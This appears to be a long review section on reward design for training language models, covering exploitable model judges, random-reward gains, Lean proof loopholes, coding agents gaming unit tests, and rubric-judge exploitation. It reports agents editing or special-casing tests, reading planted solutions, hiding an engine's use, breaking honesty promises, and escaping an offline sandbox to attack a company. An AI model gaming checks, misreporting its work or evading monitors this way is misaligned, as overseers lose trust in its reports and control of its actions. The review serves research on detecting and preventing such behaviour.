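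Huang and colleagues tested real verifiers by training Qwen2.5-7B on roughly the same mathematics problems with different rewards. With a rule-based verifier, the model's best average score on six benchmarks was 55.0%. Adding a small language model to recheck every rejected answer raised this to 57.3%, but training took about a quarter longer. They then fine-tuned the small model to judge answers more accurately. In tests on fixed answers, the share of its acceptances that were right rose from 68% to 73%, and the share of right answers it accepted rose from 49% to 62%. But it was worse as a reward, with a best score of 55.6% before accuracy collapsed. After about 450 iterations, the policy began to produce answers such as a single "{" or a long stretch of gibberish, which the judge accepted, so the reward rose while true accuracy fell.

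The small model was already easy to fool before fine-tuning, but Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find the exploits. A stronger policy might find them. The team saw no such exploitation with xVerify, a model that gives a verdict without writing any reasoning first. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training.

A strong model-based verifier may still be worth the risk for answers that rules handle badly. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that such a verifier had a small advantage over rules for numerical competition answers and a larger one for answers that are harder to check.

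### Improvement from random rewards

Even a correct verifier doesn't guarantee that a higher score means better reasoning. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) compared training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on correct rewards with training it on rewards that contained little or no information about which answers were right. Rewarding correct answers raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 29.1 percentage points. Rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points, assigning rewards at random by 21.4, and rewarding any answer put in a box by 13.8. Llama and OLMo models improved little under random rewards or got worse.

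A random reward has equal TPR and FPR, so the formula predicts no improvement. Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far an update can change each token's probability. With a typical limit, the probability can rise to at most 1.2 times its old value. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't reach that limit, which would be 1.08, but one with a probability of 0.02 reaches it at 0.024. Clipping therefore holds back rare tokens more than common ones, and training strengthens the model's existing tendencies. Qwen often reasoned by writing code, and its code-based answers were more often right. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* puts the share of code-based answers at about 65% before training and over 90% afterwards.

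Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspect that Qwen's pretraining data included the MATH-500 test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards produced steady gains.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both explanations. It reports gains on models outside the Qwen family and calculates that the effect of clipping is too small to matter. Its own explanation is that an accurate model gives fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce.

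In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested that idea with two versions of the OLMo-2 model, one from the end of general pretraining and one from soon after the developers had switched to more specialised data. Both versions trained on the same responses, including wrong answers, with the same random rewards. On responses written by the earlier version, the earlier version gained an average of 0.6 points over 16 runs and the later version gained 4.5. On responses written by the later version, the average gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points. The test problems were newly generated, so memorised answers can't explain the difference. Mao and colleagues conclude that the later version already had abilities it wasn't fully using, and that random rewards could sometimes bring them out. They also trained a slightly later version, which started at 20.5% accuracy, on prompts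 whose questions they had replaced with random tokens. Its best run reached 68.5% when the prompts kept the mathematics instructions, but no run got above 23% without them.

Random rewards are still a poor way to train a model, because the results vary enormously. The later version's best run went from 13.5% to 80%, while the average gain across its group of 16 runs was 4.5 points. But the experiments show that a rise in accuracy can't prove that the verifier taught the model anything. Changing the prompt alone can produce a similar rise. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the researchers behind the original experiment, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 19.4 points over its default prompt, without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a claimed improvement in reasoning should at least beat what better prompting achieves.

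### Checking reported gains

Comparisons are also misleading if the trained model gets more attempts than the original. A model that solves a problem on 20% of its attempts has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. Much of the apparent gain from RLVR may be greater reliability on problems that the original model could already solve occasionally. Tu and colleagues review evidence for this view, but they also describe long training runs that produced solutions researchers couldn't get by sampling the original model.

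They then tested seven published models again with the same prompts, verifier and number of attempts, averaging over 32 samples per problem.

| Model and test | Published score | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 46.7% | 30.9% |
| STILL-3-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 39.3% | 31.5% |
| Polaris-7B, AIME 2024 | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Polaris-7B, AMC 2023 | 89.0% | 93.6% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 50.0% | 51.6% |

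The published score was higher in eight of the 14 comparisons and lower in six, with an average difference of about two points. These are scores after training, so a lower one doesn't mean the training failed. But the largest differences are as big as many claimed improvements. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and the random seed and sampling settings alone can shift a score by three to five points.

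Tu and colleagues also tested for contamination by showing models only the first 80% of each problem. Three Qwen models got the final answer right on 58–60% of MATH-500 problems but on at most 3.3% of problems from AIME 2025, which came out later. AIME problems are much harder, so some of this gap would exist without any memorisation.

To rule out these problems, they ask researchers to compare models using the same number of attempts, repeat each test with at least three random seeds, report how often models abstain and how well calibrated they are, and include a test set that shows no sign of contamination. They include calibration because training on right-or-wrong rewards can leave a model overconfident.

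### Proofs that a computer can check

A verifier that compares final answers gives full marks to a lucky guess or a faulty argument that reaches the right answer. Formal proof removes this weakness. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, people or models write statements and proofs in enough detail for a small program called the kernel to check every step against Lean's axioms and definitions. The kernel checks proofs independently, so bugs in the tools that search for proofs cannot let a false theorem through.

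The strongest reward signal available in mathematics is a proof that passes the check of a proof assistant's kernel, the small program that verifies each step. This check needs no answer key, and persuasive wording can't earn credit. A policy can still exploit faults in the software around the kernel. For example, Lean lets a user write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and issues only a warning, so a training program that checks only for error messages would reward an empty proof.

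A larger gap lies between the formal statement and the intended problem, because the kernel checks only whether the proof establishes the statement as written. Lean's conventions make mistakes easy. For example, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers, so a translation that subtracts natural numbers can turn a true theorem into a false one. A translator can also introduce contradictory assumptions by accident. Suppose a translator means to assume that n is greater than 2 and less than 20, but types 2 instead of 20. No number is both greater than 2 and less than 2, so any conclusion follows, and a very short proof earns the full reward.

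Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in our formal benchmarking*, audited five Lean benchmarks and reported 4,833 findings, 398 of which they proved mechanically, according to Gupta and Joshi. Some statements were trivially true and some testing programs had loopholes, which inflates scores. Other statements were unprovable, which lowers scores. In training, an unprovable statement mostly wastes computing time, because every attempt fails and GRPO gets no signal. A trivial statement does more harm because it rewards the policy for looking for contradictions instead of doing mathematics. If the policy also writes the statement, it can choose an easy one, much as a model scored only on its confidence can choose an answer that is sure to be wrong.

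In *JURY-RL* (2026), the model answers each question several times, and its most common answer counts as correct only if the system can translate it into Lean and prove it. This pipeline had a precision of 84.5%, so about 15 of every 100 answers it accepted were wrong, probably because of translation errors. Rule-based verifiers with a reliable answer key have a precision of over 99%. But *JURY-RL* needs no answer key, and one model trained this way averaged 35.4% on nine benchmarks, almost the same as the 35.6% it reached when it was rewarded for matching known correct answers.

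Simpler programs can check some mathematical claims without a full proof. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model proposes counterexamples, and a program written for each theorem tests them. One of the researchers independently judged 177 proposals and agreed with the program on 173. Two of the 101 that the program had accepted were invalid. One satisfied the theorem's other conditions but didn't contradict its conclusion.

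Checking a statement takes human judgement, but far less than checking proofs does. A mathematician has to read each statement only once, and the kernel can then check any number of attempted proofs.

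## Unit tests as the reward for writing code

Few programs come with a formal proof that they do what their users want, so developers check them with tests. A unit test runs a small part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Tests take little compute to run and need no learned judge, so they are an obvious reward for training coding models. But each test covers only one case. A coding model also often works as an agent that reads and edits files and runs commands, sometimes on the same computer that holds the tests.

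### Passing without solving the task

A program that gives wrong results on 1% of all possible inputs will pass ten randomly chosen tests 90% of the time, and a hundred tests 37% of the time. Training repeatedly on the same tests makes this worse, because the reward favours programs that fail only on inputs the tests don't cover.

Some programs pass by special-casing, which means recognising the test inputs and returning the expected results. A function that should identify prime numbers might contain only a list of the primes that appear in the tests. Other programs leave out something that no test checks, such as the handling of unusual inputs. An agent can also change the tests, the program that runs them or the recorded result, so that the score no longer depends on the code. It may also copy an existing solution that it can access. The copied code may be correct, but the agent didn't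 do the work that the test was meant to measure.

Cheating matters most on hard tasks. Suppose a policy makes 64 attempts at a task without being told how to cheat, and two of them happen to special-case the tests. If no honest attempt passes, GRPO gives each of the two cheating attempts an advantage of +5.6, and the update reinforces only those two. If 32 honest attempts also pass, each cheating attempt gets only +0.94, the same as each honest success.

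### Measuring how often agents cheat

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gave an early account of this behaviour in leading models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found models exploiting bugs in its scoring code or subverting a task's set-up to get impossibly high scores. When asked, the models disavowed such strategies and showed they knew users didn't want them, so misunderstanding was not a good explanation for their behaviour.

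Cheating is hard to count because a score doesn't show how an agent earned it, so somebody has to read the record of what the agent did. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using tests that no program can pass while following the written task. Its tasks are programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench and software repairs from SWE-bench, with tests that a language model altered to contradict the written task. The "one-off" version has one test that requires a wrong result, and the "conflicting" version has tests that require two different results for the same input. The instructions gave the written task priority over the tests and forbade changes to the tests, so any pass counted as a cheat. For SWE-bench, the researchers discarded altered tests that the original repair or an empty one could pass.

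GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench puzzles. The conflicting version is the cleaner measure because a model that passes a one-off task may have treated the test as right and the description as out of date, which is common in real software. The conflicting tasks require two answers to one question, which no sensible reading of a task would support.

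Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheats on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. GPT-5 and o3 also special-cased the tests, redefined what it means for two values to be equal, or made a function's result depend on how many times the test had called it.

Contradictory tests are rare in practice, so Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, kept the tasks solvable but gave agents a chance to cheat. They added a folder containing the reference solution and the tests to each of 89 command-line tasks, and monitoring software recorded every time an agent opened one of those files. They ran five models with no instruction about shortcuts and with each of four increasingly specific warnings.

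| Runs in which the agent opened the planted files | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 34.5% | 30.7% | 22.7% | 44.9% | 47.7% |
| Avoid unintended ways to solve the task | 15.9% | 17.4% | 11.8% | 25.0% | 59.8% |
| Avoid exploiting an information leak | 5.7% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 5.7% | 52.3% |
| Don't access solutions or tests | 0% | 1.1% | 0% | 3.4% | 7.0% |
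| Don't read this folder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.5% | 16.3% |

Roth and colleagues consider the second row the most realistic, because a developer can ask an agent not to cheat but can't list flaws that nobody has found. In that setting, agents cheated more on harder tasks. In half of the runs where an agent cheated, it first did so in the first quarter of the run.

They call their rates a lower bound because the monitors detect only the planted shortcuts. But opening a file isn't always cheating. A note in the folder explained what the files were for and didn't forbid reading them. In one run without an instruction to leave the folder's contents unread, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. Other cases are much more clearly cheating. When told not to read the folder's contents, GLM-5.2 ran the files instead and reasoned that running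 them might be allowed.

How often a model cheats depends as much on the benchmark as on the model. Roth and colleagues also tested four of their models, all except Gemini, on ImpossibleBench and a third benchmark, *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), which uses LiveCodeBench problems with test files that an agent can easily edit. The four models cheated on 78% to 100% of the ImpossibleBench tasks and on at most 2% of the EvilGenie tasks. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most often when Roth and colleagues planted a solution and least often on ImpossibleBench.

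### Rates in late 2026

Some of the newest models rarely cheat on at least one independent test. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Of the models released in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Gray Swan keeps the tasks private so that developers can't train on them.

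Gray Swan has run this test on 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports scores of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Small differences mean little, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The scenarios also include offences unrelated to unit tests. In one, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using.

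A model with a low average rate of cheating can still cheat often in a particular situation. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told Astra that a test would measure its ability to play chess, and left a chess engine on the computer. Astra used the engine in all 20 games and never disclosed it. Hoang then defined "your own ability" as what the model could work out for itself. Astra played five more games without the engine, and lost. In Hoang's interpretation, a model trained to use tools could reasonably have counted the engine as part of its ability. That is a fair defence of using the engine, but a weaker defence of not disclosing it.

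### What training on tests teaches

These benchmarks measure finished models, so they don't show whether reinforcement learning caused the cheating. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares four pairs of open models, each consisting of a model and a version of it that the developers trained to reason. In every pair, the version trained to reason exploited flaws in tasks more often, with relative increases from 32% to 170%. The paper suggests that some models may have learned to cheat while training on coding tasks.

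However, EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Its training runs covered several kinds of coding task and training settings. The two findings are compatible because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the policy already tries. A small model that never finds an exploit gets no reward for one, while a stronger model on a longer run has many more chances to find one.

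In a November 2025 study, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models trained on overt reward hacking also behaved worse on prompts unrelated to the training tasks. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites this study as evidence that a habit of cheating on tests could develop into sabotaging research.

The result depends partly on how the training prompts present the cheating. In inoculation prompting, the prompt permits or requests the shortcut that earns reward, so the model is not disobeying anyone by taking it. According to Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, this reduces the wider misbehaviour because it narrows the gap between what the developer asks for and what is rewarded, but the protection is only partial. The best wording may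 therefore differ between training and use. A prompt that forbids cheating discourages it in a finished model, but if cheating still earns reward during training, the same prompt there means the model is rewarded for ignoring instructions.

### Models that follow the grader

One explanation for such wide effects is that training teaches a general strategy as well as particular tricks. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader is whatever scores the output, such as a test program or a judge model. This definition covers a model that writes excellent code because it expects a grader to check it, but not one that special-cases tests out of habit.

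When the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model and a well-aligned one produce the same outputs. To distinguish them, Højmark and colleagues made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other swapped the two preferences. The researchers gave both copies the same task and compared their behaviour. If a copy does what its documents said the grader rewards, its belief about the grader must be affecting its behaviour.

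The researchers didn't state the preferences in the prompt because a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test. When they did try this with GPT-5.5, the model identified the contrast between user and grader as a test and submitted the code the user would prefer.

The main experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a capabilities training run, without safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest but could finish the work only by breaking that promise.

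| Share of runs in which the model broke its promise | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it had read any of the documents. Both sets of documents discuss honesty, which may have made the models more honest, so the difference between the columns is more informative than either figure alone.

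Højmark and colleagues repeated the comparison on 14 coding evaluations with harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The grader's supposed preference influenced the model more as training went on, while the relative influence of other parties, such as users and developers, changed little. Training gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, specifically to cheat had a similar effect, raising its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

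These versions of o3 never reached the public, and safety training might have changed the result. But there is reason to doubt that it would have removed reward-seeking. If a well-aligned model and a reward-seeking one both behave in the ways a safety grader rewards, they earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour either. They may differ only later, on tasks that no grader scores or that a grader scores inaccurately.

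A falling rate of detected cheating can therefore mean either that a model cheats less or that it has become better at recognising tests. One model might cheat on 2% of all tasks, while another cheats whenever it judges that nobody is checking and correctly recognises 98% of tests. Both would have a measured rate of 2%, but the second may cheat nearly every time on unmonitored work. Hoang's chess result fits either explanation, because the definition gave Astra information about both what the user meant and what an evaluator would look for.

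The same uncertainty applies to improvements that developers report. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI lists better grading during reinforcement learning among the changes that improved Astra's alignment. Better grading makes honest work the best way to earn the reward, so it also improves the behaviour of a reward-seeking model, at least where the model expects a similar grader. Private tests and realistic tasks are harder to recognise, which makes the harmless explanation more likely, but comparing beliefs as Højmark and colleagues did is a more direct check.

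### Hidden tests and isolated scoring

The simplest defence is to hide the tests from the agent. When Zhong and colleagues did this, cheating on their impossible SWE-bench tasks fell almost to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original tasks. Tests often specify details that the written description leaves open, so an agent that can't read them may fail for reasons unrelated to skill. Read-only access to the tests restored performance on the original tasks. It also worked well against cheating by Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, but it can't stop an agent from special-casing the tests it reads.

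New test inputs for each attempt make special-casing much harder, because stored outputs for old inputs don't help with new ones. They also help find ordinary bugs. A program that fails on 1% of inputs has less than a 1% chance of passing 500 new random tests. But random inputs seldom trigger a fault that affects one case in a million, and even a large test suite won't reveal a missing feature if none of its tests covers it.

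Held-out tests are less useful for identifying cheating. Gabor and colleagues compared held-out tests, a model judge and a detector for edited test files with the verdicts of human reviewers. The judge agreed with the reviewers very well in clear cases, and held-out tests added little. A program with an ordinary bug can fail a held-out test as easily as one written to exploit the visible tests.

Hiding the tests does not protect the scorer if it runs where the agent works. A developer can isolate the scorer by copying only the finished code to a clean machine, restoring the original tests and running them there. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 leading models tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with an evaluation function. Simple changes that closed off these opportunities cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage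 points, a relative drop of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The models completed as many tasks as before. On harder versions of the tasks, models that had almost never cheated did so more often.

Isolation also has to block access to places where an agent could find the answer. SWE-bench uses real bugs that programmers have since fixed, so an agent that can reach newer versions of the code can look up the fix, as the US standards agency NIST noted in its own evaluations. A capable agent may also break out of its isolated environment. In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from an environment that was supposed to be offline and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

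Many existing tasks lack these protections. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an audit of 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks. Three leading models were told to pass each task without solving it, and couldn't see the scoring code. They succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22%. The audit didn't measure how often models cheat without such instructions, but a model that makes thousands of attempts per task during training may find many of the same weaknesses.

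### Reviewing what agents do

Human reviewers can read an agent's record and judge whether it earned its score, which a test can't do. They also need to distinguish cheating from faulty tasks. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that clearly cheated by downloading the exact test file it was supposed to write. Other agents pass with incorrect work only because the scorer doesn't match the task description. In those cases, the developer should fix the task, since the agent didn't deliberately exploit anything.

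Nobody can read every record from a training run, so developers use language models as monitors and check a sample by hand. METR (2025) published manually reviewed records for this purpose, including confirmed honest runs, cheating and deliberate underperformance. The monitors that Zhong and colleagues tested caught 86% to 89% of cheats on LiveCodeBench puzzles but only 42% to 65% on the longer SWE-bench tasks.

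At those rates, cancelling the reward for detected cheats may not be enough to discourage cheating. If a monitor catches 65% of cheats, cheating still earns 0.35 on average, while honest work on a task with a 20% success rate earns 0.20. Giving each detected cheat a reward of −1 instead lowers the average for cheating to −0.30, below that for honest work. But a cheat that the monitor always misses still earns the full reward, so training favours such cheats. A monitor that works well at the start of training can therefore fail to detect cheats later.

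Hu and colleagues propose a way to use a monitor without creating this incentive. They give the model some extra weights, called an adapter, and when the monitor flags an attempt, only the adapter learns from it. They remove the adapter after training. The method prevented even some cheats that the monitor couldn't detect, presumably because detected and undetected cheats have enough in common for the adapter to learn both. The experiments used only small models and simple monitors.

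When agents work together, rejecting a cheat may also come too late to stop it spreading. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When agents saw that a reviewer had accepted a teammate's cheat, they cheated 94% of the time. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. The habit carried over to new tasks, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Marking a cheat as rejected isn't enough, so developers who let agents share their work should remove rejected cheats from the shared record.

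### Changing the instructions

Instructions are easy to change and can greatly affect how often a model cheats. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench puzzles, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with the loosest prompt and 1% of the time with a strict prompt to stop and report any flawed tests. The loosest prompt asked the model to follow the description and pass all the tests, which was impossible, so part of the 92% reflects a contradictory request. The same strict prompt reduced o3's rate only to 33%. On the harder SWE-bench tasks, a strict prompt lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%.

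Prohibitions also tend to work best against the shortcuts they name. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Increasingly strict instructions lowered the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under the stricter prompts, and the remaining cheats shifted from searching the web towards probing the test equipment. Similarly, a general warning raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's cheating rate with the planted folder from 47.7% to 59.8%.

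Giving an agent a legitimate way to stop often reduces cheating more than adding another prohibition. Zhong and colleagues told models they could end a task by asking for human help if they found an error in it. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had a much smaller effect on Claude Opus 4.1. The models did only slightly worse on the original tasks.

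To train this behaviour, a developer has to choose the reward for stopping. If it is zero, stopping scores no better than failing. If it is 0.3 on every task, stopping has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt whenever the chance of success is below 30%. Penalties for wrong answers in an exam create a similar threshold for guessing. The developer could instead reward stopping only on tasks known to be impossible, and mix these with ordinary tasks. But a cheat that passes the tests still gets a reward of 1, so the agent must also be unable to access them.

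## Rubrics marked by a model judge

No test program can check whether medical advice is complete, accurate and easy to follow. For open-ended tasks like this, developers often give each prompt a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. A language model judges whether a response meets each criterion, and the weighted total becomes the reward.

### From criteria to a reward

Suppose a pregnant woman asks why her haemoglobin has fallen, and the rubric has four criteria:

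- States that blood plasma increases more than red blood cells in pregnancy (weight 5)
- Lists at least three symptoms of anaemia (weight 3)
- Advises her to talk to a doctor or midwife (weight 2)
- Contains a false medical statement (weight −2)

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use the formula

reward = (weights of good criteria met + weights of bad criteria avoided) / sum of all weights,

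ignoring minus signs. An accurate response that explains the plasma and recommends a doctor but lists no symptoms earns (5 + 2 + 2)/12 = 0.75. A second response also explains the plasma and recommends a doctor, but it lists only two symptoms and makes a false claim about iron tablets. It deserves (5 + 2)/12 = 0.58. If the judge accepts two symptoms as three and misses the false claim, the response earns 1.0, and GRPO favours it over the first. A third response might meet every criterion but bury the explanation in a page of irrelevant advice. Even a perfect judge would give it 1.0, because no criterion mentions relevance or length.

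Researchers often call the judge a verifier and group rubric rewards with verifiable ones. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats RLVR as the special case of a rubric with one criterion that a program checks. A rubric also replaces a vague question about quality with several yes-or-no questions. But a model still answers them, so the policy can exploit the judge's mistakes, as it can with a learned reward model.

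Rubrics seem to work better than asking a judge for one overall score. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model both ways, and human-written rubrics gave better results on all nine measures. Rubrics can also supplement answer checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining answer checks for closed problems with rubrics for open questions worked better than using either alone.

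### Credit for criteria that a response doesn't meet

Mahmoud and colleagues trained another Qwen2.5 model of the same size on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. For each subject, they trained once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the same responses but played no part in training. The panel's models come from three developers, one of which, OpenAI, also made both training judges.

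Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria for which the policy had just gained credit and calculated what share of these new credits, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Subject and training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits rejected by the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
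| Medicine, strong | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and was 0.36 at step 450. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, the score of the model trained with the weak judge also rose at first, from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge in much the same way.

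The rejection rates cover only new credits, which makes them hard to interpret late in training. Once a policy stops improving, a larger share of its new credits comes from borderline criteria that happen to pass one time and fail the next. Some of the rise from 39% to 65% may therefore reflect a lack of real progress rather than more exploitation. The decline on HealthBench is better evidence of harm, although the model still scored well above its starting point.

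Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 wrong credits by cause. In 36% of cases, the response met only part of the criterion, as with the two symptoms in the example. In 35%, the judge inferred something that the response never stated, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or general topic in place of the specific point. The strong judge gave about a seventh as many wrong credits, but in nearly the same proportions. Splitting a criterion with two requirements into two separate criteria should prevent many errors of the first kind, whichever judge a developer uses.

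### What the rubric leaves out

A judge can mark every criterion correctly and still reward a worse response if the rubric omits something important. To measure this second problem, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three-judge panel compare responses from the original medical model with those from the model trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it assessed overall quality without them.

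| Panel's ratings without rubrics (1 to 7) | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing, and only 9% rewarded correctness or the absence of a fault. Listing what a good answer contains is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can go wrong. Training raised the share of presence criteria that the model met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The share rose most for disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

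The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer responses contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false had almost no correlation with the rubric score. The model therefore seems to have made more errors mainly because it made more claims.

Using a stronger judge reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. The remaining loss is consistent with gaps in the rubrics, which better marking cannot fill.

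However, the assessment without rubrics was not neutral, because the judges were told to rate conciseness, count false claims and rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. That is a sensible standard for medical advice, but a panel with different instructions might have preferred the original model less often. The researchers also didn't train a model on rubrics that gave faults more weight, so their explanation rests on correlations.

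### Specialised metrics and judges that reason

Developers often choose a large general-purpose model as the judge. A specialised metric may do some of the marking better, but they may never come across one. Gehrmann analysed about 10,000 citations a year from research on evaluation metrics and about as many from research on reward models, and found that fewer than 10% crossed from one field to the other.

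He then tested CometKiwi, a translation metric from 2022, on a reward-model benchmark where the task was to pick the better of two similar translations. For English to Chinese, CometKiwi, which has only 550 million parameters, was right 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. For Chinese to English, it was right only 59% of the time, compared with 77% for GPT-4o. In a second test, on whether the source article supports a summary, a metric trained for that task had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgements. No general model, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, exceeded 0.50.

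Neither test used the metrics as rewards, so the results show accuracy on ordinary text rather than resistance to exploitation. But a developer could still use a specialised metric to check the rubric criterion "the article supports every claim" and a general model to check the others.

Making a general judge larger may only delay over-optimisation. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adapted the gold-model experiment of 2022, using gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and training smaller Qwen3 models to imitate it. Every judge that didn't reason before scoring led to over-optimisation, and larger ones mostly delayed it. Giving a 14-billion-parameter judge rubrics written by the gold judge raised its agreement with the gold judge from 0.88 to 0.90 but didn't prevent over-optimisation. Policies trained with reasoning judges scored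 well with the gold judge, and one also scored well with a different judge on a public benchmark, but they did so by deceiving the judges.

### Several judges at once

Using several judges in training helps only if they make different mistakes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) separates a group's errors into two parts. Averaging cancels the part on which the judges disagree, but the part they share remains, and a policy can exploit it. For example, if two judges mark an empty claim 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.5, but if both mark it 0.9, the average is still 0.9.

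*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tried this on school mathematics, where the researchers could check the answers. The reward was the average confidence that a solution was right across four models, including the policy. Accuracy improved at first and then fell, while the reward kept rising.

Disagreement between judges is more useful as a warning that a mark may be wrong. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model using rubrics and two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1. Averaging the judges' marks gave a HealthBench score of 0.307, compared with 0.338 for DeepSeek alone. Excluding the roughly 5% of responses on which the judges disagreed most raised the score to 0.347.

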